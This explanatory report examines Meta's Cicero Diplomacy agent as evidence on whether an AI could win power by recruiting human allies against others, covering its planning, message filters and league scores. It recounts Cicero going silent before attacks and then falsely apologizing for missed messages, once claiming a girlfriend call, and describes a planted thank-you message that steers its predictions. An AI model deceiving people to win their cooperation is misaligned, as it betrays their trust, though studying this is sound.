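# Meta's Cicero in Diplomacy as evidence about AI recruiting human allies

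## What is Diplomacy, and why do its players need allies?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of conquest and negotiation that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s. Each player commands a European great power in the years before the First World War, and before every move the players bargain and make promises they don't have to keep. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, presented Cicero, an AI system that plays the game by exchanging written messages with people. Cicero played 40 online games against humans, and Meta did not tell them that one of the seven players was a machine. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero's average score was more than double that of the human players.

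The result bears on whether an AI weaker than humanity as a whole could still gain power over it by winning some humans over against others. If takeover depends only on total strength, the AI could not do this without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, drew on the history of the Spanish conquests to dispute what the talk called a "simplistic model" of military takeover. Diplomacy can supply a case in which players start out roughly equal, a player without allies gets almost nowhere, and the outcome is a number, though one board game cannot settle the dispute.

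### The rules

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers. Each supply center counts as a point and lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet, on the map. Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey begin with three centers each and Russia with four, which leaves 12 unowned. Once those are taken, a player can gain a center only by taking it from another player. A player who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

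The only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start. A game year has two movement turns, spring and fall, and each begins with negotiation. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players at a table get 30 minutes to negotiate before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They may talk privately in twos and threes, spread rumors, make threats or put a deal in writing, but none of it binds them. Then all players secretly write one order for each of their units and reveal the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region or support another unit; a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. After the fall turn, players count their centers and add or remove units to match.

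In Cicero's games, players negotiated only through private, one-on-one written messages. A player could therefore promise the same region to two neighbors, and neither could read the messages sent to the other.

### One attack, with and without help

All units have the same strength, and a region can hold only one. Suppose a German army is in Burgundy, in eastern France, and the French player orders an army to move there from Marseilles. Because the two armies are equally strong, both stay where they are. France can repeat the order every turn, but the move will fail as long as the German army holds.

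Now suppose that England has an army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy. If the English player orders that army to support the French move, the attack has a strength of two against one. The French army enters Burgundy, and the German army has to retreat to a free neighboring region or leave the board. Wizards of the Coast illustrates the rule with two French armies, but support works the same way between countries. The receiving player cannot refuse support, so unrequested support can cause unpleasant surprises.

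Germany can defend itself in two ways. Another unit, German or foreign, can support the army in Burgundy, which makes the contest two against two, so again nobody moves. Or a unit in the Ruhr could attack the English army in Belgium, which cancels the English support even if the attack fails to take Belgium. Both defenses depend on Germany having a spare unit in the right place and seeing the attack coming, so France and England have good reason to keep their arrangement secret.

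If France brings up a second army of its own, a neighbor of similar size can usually match it. Every power also starts with only three or four units and has several neighbors to watch. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) observe that players often cannot make effective progress against others on their own, which drives them to negotiate.

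A unit that supports another gives up its own move for the turn, so in this example the English army stays in Belgium while France takes the territory. England will want something in return, and often France can offer only a promise about a later turn, which the rules don't enforce.

A support order also has to name the exact move it assists. If England supports a move from Marseilles to Burgundy and the French player decides at the last minute to enter Burgundy from Paris instead, the support has no effect. General goodwill is therefore not enough, and the two players have to agree on which unit goes where and write matching orders.

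A broken promise can do more damage than the loss of one helper. In another of the rulebook's examples, the Russian player tells the German player that a Russian army will leave Prussia. Germany then orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. But the Russian army stays where it is, so the German army can't leave Berlin and the fleet can't move in. Both German orders fail, and Russia loses nothing on the board by lying.

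Lying to Germany hurts Russia later, when it next wants Germany to believe something. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand stories from AI research (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says a player has to lie sparingly because each lie leaves the victim less willing to trust that player again. A player has only six possible allies, and not all of them have units near enough to help.

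Honest partners face a difficulty too. *The Rules of Diplomacy* states, "In order to win the game, a player must eventually stand alone." *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is a loss to the others, even though players have to form coalitions to carry out their plans. Every player knows that an ally may eventually have good reason to attack them, and has to judge when that will be.

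### How Cicero's games were scored

Outright victories are rare. Players often agree to a draw, and tournaments commonly stop at a fixed date. Cicero's games ended after the game year 1908, which allows for eight years and 16 movement turns. If nobody had reached 18 centers by then, Brown and colleagues divided the points by a sum-of-squares rule. Each player's number of centers is squared, and the player's score is that square as a share of all seven squares added together:

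score = (own centers)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all players' centers)

Take a game that ends with the players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers. The squares add up to 238.

| Centers | Share of all 34 centers | Square | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 100 | 42.0% |
| 8 | 23.5% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 36 | 15.1% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 25 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 9 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 4 | 1.7% |
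| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Seven equally skilled players would average one seventh of the points each, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for any score in such a league. Squaring the center counts favors players with more centers. The leader in the example has less than a third of the centers but gets 42% of the points. The player with five centers gets clearly less than an equal share of the points, despite holding slightly more than an equal share of the map.

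How much a player gains by capturing a center also depends on who loses it. If the leader captures one from the player in second place, the leader's score rises from 42.0% to 49.6%. Capturing one from the player with two centers raises it only to 47.3%. A strong player thus has a motive to turn on the nearest rival, and will often want weaker players' help.

The rule makes alliances more durable than they would be in a winner-takes-all version of the game, but allies still have a reason to betray each other. Two allies who took the whole map and stopped at 17 centers each would score 50% each, an excellent result for both. But an outright win gives the winner 100% and everyone else zero. At 17 centers each, either ally needs only one more to win outright, and each can see that the other is in a position to take it.

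### Fast games and silent games

Cicero played blitz games, in which each negotiation period lasted five minutes and a whole game took less than two hours. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and players in slower formats typically negotiate in more detail. Results from blitz games are therefore evidence about bargaining under time pressure, and weaker evidence about games in which two players may correspond for days about a single turn.

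Another variant forbids all messages. Players call it "no-press" or "gunboat", but this report uses the term dialogue-free Diplomacy. Its players still need support from one another and have to ask for it through their moves. Because a support order for a foreign unit that nobody is threatening has no effect on the board, other players can read it as an offer of friendship.

Zijlstra described such an offer to Dharna and colleagues. In one game without dialogue, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus, another AI system from Meta, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers early on, which players of this variant would normally take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support that they did not need. Zijlstra, an experienced player, took this to mean that Italy wanted to cooperate, and began to work with it without having received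 any message from it. This left Austria a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's recollection of one game, and it was Zijlstra who interpreted the support orders as friendly.

### Why the methods that mastered chess are not enough

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Games of this kind have a strategy called a minimax equilibrium. In a balanced game, where neither side has a built-in advantage, a player who follows this strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With enough computing power and memory, a program can in principle find it through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself and learning from the results. The program doesn't need to know anything about people. It doesn't need to talk to them either, because an opponent whose interests are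 exactly opposed has no reason to believe the program's messages.

The guarantee no longer holds when success depends on partners. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If copies of a program learned to cooperate from scratch, with a free channel for messages, they would almost certainly not end up speaking English. They might understand one another perfectly but be useless as partners to an English speaker. More computing power would not help, because nothing in the game favors English over any other code.

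Support orders raise the same problem, even without language. Two players who agree to attack a third must still settle which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but only if both players follow the same one. A program that has practiced only with copies of itself learns one set of such habits, but that practice provides no evidence of whether humans share them.

An experiment from the year before separates this difficulty from the size of the game, in which a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders on a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They first tried it on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the same map, orders and 18-center target. Over 26 games against top human players of this version, DORA averaged 78% after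 a statistical correction for luck.

They then trained DORA for the seven-player game without dialogue and seated one copy among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games. DORA scored 11.0%, less than an equal share. One SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored only 1.1%. They also tested two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, and a single copy of one among six of the other scored between 3% and 8%. SearchBot is only a stand-in for human players. But the last comparison involves no human habits, and its result is hard to explain unless each version had learned conventions that the other did not share.

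Self-play from scratch was enough for superhuman six-player poker, so having more than two players is not in itself the obstacle. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked there because poker gives its players few opportunities to cooperate.

Meta's researchers addressed this problem by training Diplodocus through self-play to seek a high score, with a penalty for straying too far from the moves people make. In a tournament of 200 games without dialogue, involving 62 human participants, each game had one program playing against six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other player who played more than two games. Because the opponents were people, the case that a strong player can recruit human partners by learning their conventions does not rest on simulations.

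In full Diplomacy, a program also has to converse well. Meta called Diplomacy "a game about people rather than pieces" in *CICERO* (2022), its announcement of the system, and warned that an agent that does not talk like a real person will not find other players willing to work with it.

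## How did Cicero plan moves and write messages to win allies?

A Diplomacy player who wants help has to persuade another player to write one exact order, and a blitz game allows five minutes for it. Meta's researchers divided this work between a planning engine, which chose moves, and a language model, which wrote messages about them. They added smaller models that rejected bad messages or decided when to write. An essay in Communications of the ACM calls the result "an exquisitely engineered structure with many moving parts" and stresses that it took laborious work by specialists from several fields.

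### One turn from start to finish

Take the Burgundy example again, this time with Cicero as France. It has an army in Marseilles, Germany has one in Burgundy, and England has one in Belgium. Cicero's turn then runs like this:

1. From the board and its conversations so far, Cicero predicts which orders each of the other six players is likely to write.
2. A planning procedure shifts these predictions toward orders that would serve each player well. It then picks Cicero's own best orders in response.
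3. For the conversation with England, Cicero pairs its own planned orders (Marseilles to Burgundy) with orders for England (Belgium supports Marseilles to Burgundy). This pair is the intent.
4. The language model writes several candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's prospects.
6. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages. Every message it sends or receives starts the planning again.
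7. When the negotiation period ends, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan.

In Meta's example, an intent in which England supports France into Burgundy might produce the message "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

### Attaching a plan to every message

The researchers trained Cicero on data from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy online. Of these games, 40,408 included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all. The researchers started with a language model that had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and was already trained on internet text, then tuned it to predict the next message in these games. Its input included the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players and the sender's skill rating on a five-step scale. During play, they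 always set the rating to the top step so the model would imitate the better players.

This tuning was not enough. In SuperDataScience's podcast interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), Alexander Holden Miller, who managed research engineers on the project, said that a model trained this way produces messages that sound like Diplomacy but break its rules. It might suggest convoying a fleet or moving to a region out of reach. That was the situation in 2022, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a harness that lets any large language model play the full game. Even a model that imitated players perfectly would only have written what a typical player might write, whether or not it helped Cicero.

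Brown and colleagues gave Cicero's dialogue model an intent as an additional input. They define a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely write if neither said anything more after it. The model was trained on human messages paired with their intents, so it learned how the words depend on the plan. During play, the planning engine supplied the intent.

The difficulty was that the game records contain no intents. They show what people wrote and which orders they submitted at the end of the turn, but a player may have lied, or changed plans after a later message. So the researchers trained a second model to predict orders from conversation, and used it to label every message in the collection. They took several steps to make the labels follow the words:

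- They left out the 5% of turns in which players seemed least truthful. To find these, they measured how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn.
- They cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label, so that later changes of plan had no influence.
- They added an invented exchange in which both players confirm that they have entered their orders. The model then predicted orders as if the two had just closed a deal.

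In one of the researchers' examples, England asks whether France wants support for its army in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England replies, "Alright i'll support you in." The reply doesn't mention a region, but its label is an order for the fleet in the North Sea to support the move from Belgium to Holland. The researchers labeled a small test set of 194 messages by hand. A simpler version of the labeling model predicted the right orders for 77% of them, and the final version did so for 97%.

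Intents made the messages better, though most were still not notably good. Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written each one. With intents, the share of messages consistent with the plan rose from 83% to 93%, and the share the experts considered notably good by the standard of an average human player rose from 29% to 37%.

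How far an intent steers the wording is easiest to see with a fixed position. Brown and colleagues gave the model one situation, with Cicero as England, and changed only the plan. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, the model asked both countries for support. When it was to land in Norway and send a fleet against Russia, the model told Germany about both moves, but its message to Russia asked only whether Russia would mind an army in Norway. (How honest this made Cicero is a question for a later section.)

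### How one false thank-you fools an imitator

Cicero's planning also began by imitating human players. Another model, tuned on the same games, predicted all seven players' orders from the board and the messages one player had seen. Its output was a policy, which assigns a probability to each action a player might take. An action is a full set of orders for the turn. The researchers call it the anchor policy because the rest of the planning stays close to these predictions.

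Cicero can't choose its moves well just by predicting what a person would do after the same conversation, because a false message can sway the model that makes the prediction. In an example from the supplement by Brown and colleagues, this model plays England and puts a probability of about 94% on convoying an army to Norway, the natural move. Russia would much prefer that the army go to Belgium, and sends a message thanking England for agreeing to convoy it there. England has not agreed to this, but the model now puts 85% on Belgium.

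The likely cause is that people thank one another for an agreement only when they have made one. The thanks and the move therefore nearly always occur together in the training games, so the model treats the thanks as evidence that England will go to Belgium. Miller said that earlier work on negotiating programs had found this weakness, and called it a backdoor. It would be ruinous for a program that is supposed to win allies, since anyone who discovered it could direct the program's armies with one sentence a turn.

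### Planning that stays close to human habits

Cicero's remedy was piKL, a planning method that assumes each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. It gives each player a modified utility:

U = expected score − λ × D(policy, anchor policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all actions, of the action's probability in the policy multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the action's probability in the anchor policy. D is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy favors actions that people would rarely choose. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily piKL penalizes this divergence. When λ is large, piKL predicts that the player will do what people normally do in that situation, and when it is small, that the player will try to maximize their score.

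The policy that maximizes this utility has a simple form:

probability of an action ∝ anchor probability × exp(value ÷ λ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the value is the action's expected score, given what the other players do. Because the others also adjust, Cicero repeated the calculation 256 times for each pair of players, updating both policies as it went and averaging over the rounds.

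An invented example shows how conversation affects planning. England can support France into Burgundy, which gives England an expected score of 0.20, or attack France, which gives it 0.23. The other players' behavior is held fixed, so one calculation is enough. If λ is 0.03, the attack's advantage of 0.03 equals one λ, so piKL multiplies the odds of an attack by e, or about 2.72.

| Anchor probability of support | Weight of support | Weight of attack | Predicted support |
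|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 | 46% |

The first row might represent England before any talks. In the second, France and England have had a friendly exchange. People who talk like that usually go on to cooperate, so the anchor probability of support has risen to 0.7. This raises the predicted chance of support from 8% to 46%, even though the board hasn't changed and the attack is still worth more.

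The second row also shows how the formula balances a higher score against staying close to the anchor. The mixture with 46% support gives England a modified utility of 0.212, the highest of any mixture. Following the anchor exactly would give 0.209, and always attacking would give 0.194, because the penalty would be larger than the extra score.

A friendly message has much less effect when the move it suggests is bad. If supporting France were worth only 0.05 to England, attacking would be better by six times λ, and the odds of an attack would rise about 400-fold. Even with the anchor policy giving support a probability of 0.7, the predicted chance of support would then be below 1%. Planning protects Cicero against the false thank-you in the same way. The message still shifts the anchor policy toward Belgium, but if sending the army there is a blunder, the move's low value pushes its probability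 back down.

Some evidence suggests that people play roughly like this. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) compared piKL with plain imitation in dialogue-free Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did, and it scored much higher against six copies of the imitating program.

No single λ fits every player, so Cicero used a refinement from Diplodocus that treats λ as unknown, and gave equal probability to six values from 0.001 to 0.3. In the invented case, a player with the lowest value attacks regardless of what has been said, while one with the highest supports France 68% of the time after the friendly exchange. Averaged over all six values, predicted support is about 7% before the exchange and 31% after it. Cicero also raised λ in uncertain positions and multiplied it by ten on the first turn, when people's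 openings vary a great deal. A plan that works across this range can succeed whether England acts mostly on calculation or mostly on habit.

### Keeping a plot secret from its victim

Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so a prediction of a player's moves can't rely on messages that player hasn't seen. If France and England agree to attack Burgundy together, France must not assume that Germany will respond to the agreement, because Germany has not heard of it. Brown and colleagues found that running piKL for all seven players at once leads to this error, because it treats every conversation as common knowledge.

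Cicero ran the procedure six times, once with each other player. In the run with Germany, it based the anchor policies only on the board, the recent moves and the messages between France and Germany. A model that needs less compute and didn't use messages filled in orders for the remaining five players. In this prediction, Germany doesn't know about the plot and may well leave its army in Burgundy without support.

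Each run compared only a shortlist of actions, because a player has far too many to check. Cicero drew 30 from the anchor policy and 30 from a policy learned in self-play, which could contribute strong moves that people tend to overlook. It kept the 35 that the anchor policy rated most likely. Other players could also put moves on the list. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team explained that when someone suggested an unexpected move, Cicero would evaluate it and play it if it was good.

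Six separate predictions don't account for coordination among the other players. For example, Germany may have agreed to support a French move into either the Ruhr or Munich. A third player can't tell which, but can be fairly sure that the support and the move will match. Cicero therefore drew 1,000 combinations of everyone's predicted orders and gave more weight to those that fit together as human allies' orders usually do.

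Only then did it choose its own action, the one with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × ln(anchor probability)

The second term favors what a person would do after the same conversations, so it favors keeping to what Cicero has said. But its multiplier is small, so if people would choose one action ten times as often as another, the first gets a bonus of only 0.7 percentage points of expected score. Conversations therefore affected Cicero's predictions of other players a good deal but had little effect on its own choice, mostly deciding between moves of nearly equal value.

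An example from Brown and colleagues puts the parts together. Cicero, as France, is stuck in a fight with England and has just proposed a truce, so that each can turn elsewhere. The researchers tried three replies:

- England accepts, on condition that the French fleet withdraws to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts with 85% probability that England's fleet will leave the Channel. It pulls its own fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies off the coast.
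- England says it cannot trust France after being at war all game. Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability, keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh.
- England accepts, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are, because emptying both regions would expose it too much.

The third reply, like the false thank-you, combines friendly wording with a request that would harm Cicero. Cicero accepted the harmless part of the offer and ignored the rest.

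### Learning what a position is worth

All these calculations need a value for each action, an estimate of each player's final score if the game continues from the resulting position. The webDiplomacy records contained only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence of how good a position was halfway through. The researchers therefore had Cicero's planner generate more games by self-play. As with Diplodocus, they kept this training close to human play, here through a form of piKL with a fixed anchor policy learned from human games.

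Simulating conversation in the self-play games would have taken an extreme amount of computation, so the researchers relied on the effects of conversation on people's orders. When two allies have talked, one orders a support and the other orders the matching move. A model that predicts all seven players' orders together learns that such orders occur together, even though its input includes no messages. The researchers kept self-play close to this model's predictions, so the resulting value estimates applied to games in which players make private deals.

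This seems to have worked as they intended. They compared the resulting value model with one trained as if all players decided independently. Against six simulated opponents that coordinated their orders, the new model scored 55% and the older one 47%. Against programs that acted independently, the new model did worse, scoring 22% to the older one's 26%. A value model trained on the assumption that players make deals therefore helps only among players who make them, as human players do.

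Cicero therefore evaluated positions entirely from the board and the orders. A message could raise Cicero's expected score by changing what another player would do that turn, but not by building goodwill for later.

### Choosing what to ask for

Planning gives Cicero its own orders and a prediction of each other player's orders. The intent for a message to England combines Cicero's own orders with the orders it will propose to England, which it still has to choose.

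Cicero considered an action for England only if it was reasonably likely both in piKL's prediction for England and as something a person would bring up at that point in the conversation. In each case, the action had to be at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Cicero proposed whichever of the qualifying actions was best for itself. If none qualified, it used the action a person would most probably have talked about.

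Suppose that piKL predicts three actions for England, again with invented numbers, and that all three would be natural things to discuss.

| England's action | Predicted probability | France's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in Belgium | 60% | 0.18 |
| Support Marseilles to Burgundy | 37% | 0.24 |
| Move to Holland and leave Belgium open | 3% | 0.27 |

France would gain most if England left Belgium, but at 3% that move is below the 6% cutoff, so Cicero asks for the support order instead.

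This rule gives no weight to England's welfare, but it will often produce offers that suit both sides. piKL gives an action by England a high probability for one of two reasons. The action may be good for England, so that the calculating types in the range of λ choose it, which limits Cicero's requests to moves that benefit both players. Or people in England's position may usually take that action after such a conversation, which lets Cicero request moves that serve only itself, provided England seems willing to make them.

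Meta's project page for Cicero includes several exchanges that fit this account, though a company picks its best examples for such a page. In one, Italy asked Cicero, which was playing Austria, whether to attack Turkey or go west. Cicero recommended the "lepanto", a known plan in which Italy ships an army into Turkish territory. Italy agreed and asked for help the following year, and Cicero promised it. Both countries stood to gain from Turkey's defeat. Meta points out that the plan would also occupy Italian units that might otherwise have attacked Austria.

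On a later turn, Italy offered to support Cicero into the Aegean Sea. Cicero asked Italy to sail to the Eastern Mediterranean instead, and Italy agreed. According to Meta, this committed Italy more deeply to the alliance and left Austria less exposed to Italian units. In another game, Cicero, playing Germany, sought the return of Munich from France and an assurance about Holland. France demanded Liverpool and a promise that Germany would not attack London. Cicero accepted, and France agreed to leave Munich.

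Finally, Cicero extended the intent with likely orders for both players up to the next movement turn, so that its messages could refer to the near future. It predicted these orders with a model of human play rather than planning them, partly to save time.

### Throwing away bad messages

Even with a sound intent, the language model made many mistakes. It contradicted earlier messages, referred to moves that had never happened and miscounted units by one or two. Experts read the messages from 11 games that an earlier version had played against people and marked about a quarter as nonsense, and one such message can be enough to lose an ally.

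The first defense was a group of 16 classifiers, models that sort messages into sensible and faulty. The researchers trained them on real messages and corrupted versions of those messages, made for instance by swapping Paris for Picardy or by blanking out words and having a weak model fill them in. Each classifier learned to detect a particular kind of faulty message, and Cicero dropped any message that at least one classifier flagged. The group detected 83% of the nonsense in a test set of 362 messages. During the league games it rejected 53% of what the language model wrote, and figures from the tuning stage suggest that most of the rejected messages were harmless.

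A second filter checked whether a message matched the plan. It rejected messages that made Cicero's intended orders look noticeably less likely than they had before the message. The researchers tested it on 1,013 messages, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the intent, and it caught 65% of those 20. So some contradictions will have slipped through, though 20 cases are too few to say what share.

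The third filter dealt with the risk that the model would tell an enemy where Cicero was going to attack, since the intent contains Cicero's real orders. Miller gave the example of a unit that can attack either of two centers while the opponent has one unit to cover both. The opponent has a 50% chance of guessing which center to cover, but can block the attack for certain if Cicero mentions its target.

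To catch such slips, Cicero wrote eight messages and reran its planning as though it had sent each one, to estimate how the message would change the recipient's predicted moves and, as a result, the expected score of Cicero's planned orders. If the best and worst scores differed by more than a small threshold, Cicero discarded the three lowest-scoring messages and chose at random among the rest. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When experts compared discarded messages with selected ones and had a preference, they preferred the selected message in 62% of cases.

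Markus Zijlstra, the expert player on the team, remembers a stronger effect. He told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero tended to stop writing to a player it was about to attack or annoy, because its candidate messages were honest about the plan and the filter rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time. The player often accepted this and went on cooperating.

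The published filter cannot have caused that silence by itself, since dropping three messages out of eight always leaves five. The other filters may have removed the rest. Miller, too, mentioned that the filters could reject every reply Cicero had written. Zijlstra supposes the apology came from the training data, in which people make similar apologies after a gap in the conversation.

Simple rules also limited what Cicero could send. It could not repeat a message word for word within a turn or send the same player two very short messages in a row. Other rules blocked insults and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", that refer to life outside the game. The list did not catch every such reference. Miller recalled that when a player complained about Cicero's silence, it answered that it had been on a call with its girlfriend.

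### When to write, and to whom

Diplomacy players who wait for others to write find few allies. Cicero used a separate model, trained on the timing of human messages, to decide whether to message each of the other six players. Because this model imitated average players, Cicero would have sent too few messages. In the webDiplomacy games, the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The model also didn't take Cicero's intent as input, so Cicero could fail to message a partner on a turn when its plan depended on them.

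The researchers added two rules to correct this. Under the first, Cicero tried to send every player at least one message at the start of each turn for the first two game years. The second applied throughout the game. Cicero tried to message a player, whether or not that player had written first, if its initial plan had one of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on about two thirds of turns.

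When Cicero wrote its first message of a game, it had no earlier conversation whose style it could continue, so the researchers had Diplomacy experts write a stock of good openings. They placed two of these in Cicero's message history beforehand, as if it had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the one written with these examples in 73% of cases.

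The remaining problem was speed, because Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message and, in the original design, started again whenever a message came in. With six people writing to it in a five-minute period, it might never have finished a message. For blitz games, the researchers therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine, which restarted only when the player in that conversation wrote. As a result, the machine handling England could send a message based on a slightly older plan that did not account for Germany's latest message. A seventh machine kept revising Cicero's orders until the deadline as messages came in from all six players.

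## How well did Cicero score in the 2022 league?

Bakhtin and colleagues reported that Cicero's mean score was 25.8% over 40 blitz games in a webDiplomacy.net league, played between 19 August and 13 October 2022. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3%. Cicero faced 82 different people, and the site hid usernames during play. Over 72 hours of games, it sent 5,277 messages, or about 22 per opponent per game.

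### Who the opponents were

Meta's researchers first planned to test Cicero in games with 24 hours per turn, according to a Reddit exchange between AnArgumentativeFool and MetaAI_Official. One such game can take months, so the researchers could not collect enough of them and switched to five-minute turns. They expected the slow format to be harder for Cicero because people send about as many messages but write much longer ones, and have time to question its mistakes, which can lead it to make more. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion who co-wrote the paper, thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense, because players would write longer messages and still have to bargain quickly.

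Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league, and Goff credited Markus Zijlstra of Cicero's team with much of the work of organizing it. The field was mixed. In a second exchange, among edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official, the team said that it included newcomers as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. Specialist-Regret241, a self-described poor player who had done better than Cicero in two games and worse in one, saw a wide range of skill but nobody whom Diplomacy players would place at the top of the game. (The same player later added that some participants who had helped with testing and design were "pretty good".)

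### The arithmetic behind "more than double"

Meta AI advertised that Cicero "achieved more than 2x the average score of its opponents". This sounds like a second finding, but it follows from the first. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so if Cicero averages 25.8%, the other six must average

(100% − 25.8%) ÷ 6 = 12.4%

By the same arithmetic, anyone who averages more than 25% scores more than double their opponents' average. One human player averaged 35.1% over 11 games, more than triple the average of the other six players in those games.

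The more useful comparison is with an equal share, 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. Its mean of 25.8% could have come from many solid finishes or from a few outright victories and a lot of failures. Each outright victory counts as 100%, so Cicero won at most ten of its 40 games outright.

### Where Cicero ranked

Brown and colleagues listed the mean score and number of games of all 83 players, and Cicero was 10th. Its place depends on how many games a player needs to have played to count:

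| Players counted | Number of players | Cicero's place | Cicero is in the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| At least 2 games | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| At least 3 games | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| At least 5 games | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

Bakhtin and colleagues claimed that Cicero placed in the top 10% "of participants who played more than one game", which is true only with that condition or a similar one. The condition is reasonable because a single result depends heavily on luck, so a ranking that includes people who played once will have many of them at the top and at the bottom. Six of the nine people above Cicero had played only one game, scoring up to 49%, and so had 13 of the 14 people who scored zero.

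That leaves three people with a higher average score than Cicero. One averaged 35.1% over 11 games, another 30.4% over four and the third 27.5% over two.

The list also shows that the field was uneven. The median human player averaged about 7%, half of an equal share. Weighted by number of games, scores averaged 14.4% for the 18 people who played five or more games and 10.0% for everyone else. Cicero's score was therefore 1.8 times that of the regular players, a smaller lead than in the headline comparison but still a large one.

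The ranking slightly favors Cicero because every human result comes from games against Cicero, which never played against itself. A person of average skill in this league would have scored 12.4%, rather than the 14.3% that an even split among seven players would give.

Cicero also came first among 21 participants in an eight-game tournament. Each participant could play up to six games, and only the average of their best three counted. This favored frequent players, who could drop their worst results. The eight games had 56 seats. Six participants played at least five games each, filling at least 30 seats, which left at most 26 for the other 15 participants, or fewer than two games each on average. Cicero therefore had only a handful of serious competitors for first place. The tournament was also part of the league, so it adds little independent evidence.

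### How much can 40 games show?

Neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues gave an error range for the league score, but Brown and colleagues gave error ranges for simulated games, which allow a rough estimate. In one set of 280 simulated games, a version of Cicero with a weaker value model also happened to average 25.8%, with a margin of 1.5 percentage points. The league had one seventh as many games. If the margin is one standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) and league results varied about as much from game to game, the league score's standard error would be √7 times as large, or about 4 points. A 95% range would then run from roughly 18% to 34%.

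That whole range is above 14.3%, so luck probably doesn't explain Cicero's lead over the average player. Cicero's exact rank is much less certain. The person with 35.1% played only 11 games, and on the same assumptions the standard error of that average is between 7 and 8 points. That person's score and Cicero's are too close to tell who was the better player. The same is true of the person just below Cicero, who averaged 24.5% over six games.

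The draw for countries adds to the luck. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games in which versions of Cicero played one another. Playing France rather than Russia, the median country, raised a version's expected gain by 2.8 supply centers. Such differences largely even out over 40 games, but they can decide the average of someone who plays two or three.

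More games of the same kind would not have settled how Cicero compares with the best players, because the league had no fixed panel of top players for it to face repeatedly. The 82 people filled 240 seats, about three each, and 37 of them met Cicero only once. An essay in Communications of the ACM called the results "genuinely impressive" but said Cicero was not yet at or near world-champion level, since its rank came from playing a mix of professionals and amateurs.

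The format may have helped Cicero too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that five-minute turns give a person very little time to think and write to six others, but give a computer plenty. He also thought that many people don't plan for a fixed end in 1908 until it is close, while Cicero planned for it throughout. He would not have expected Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. The point about time is persuasive, and the team's own remarks about 24-hour games support it. The effect of the end date is harder to judge, because a program with good endgame tactics might have gained from a few more game years.

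### "Mastered", "trounced" and "human-level"

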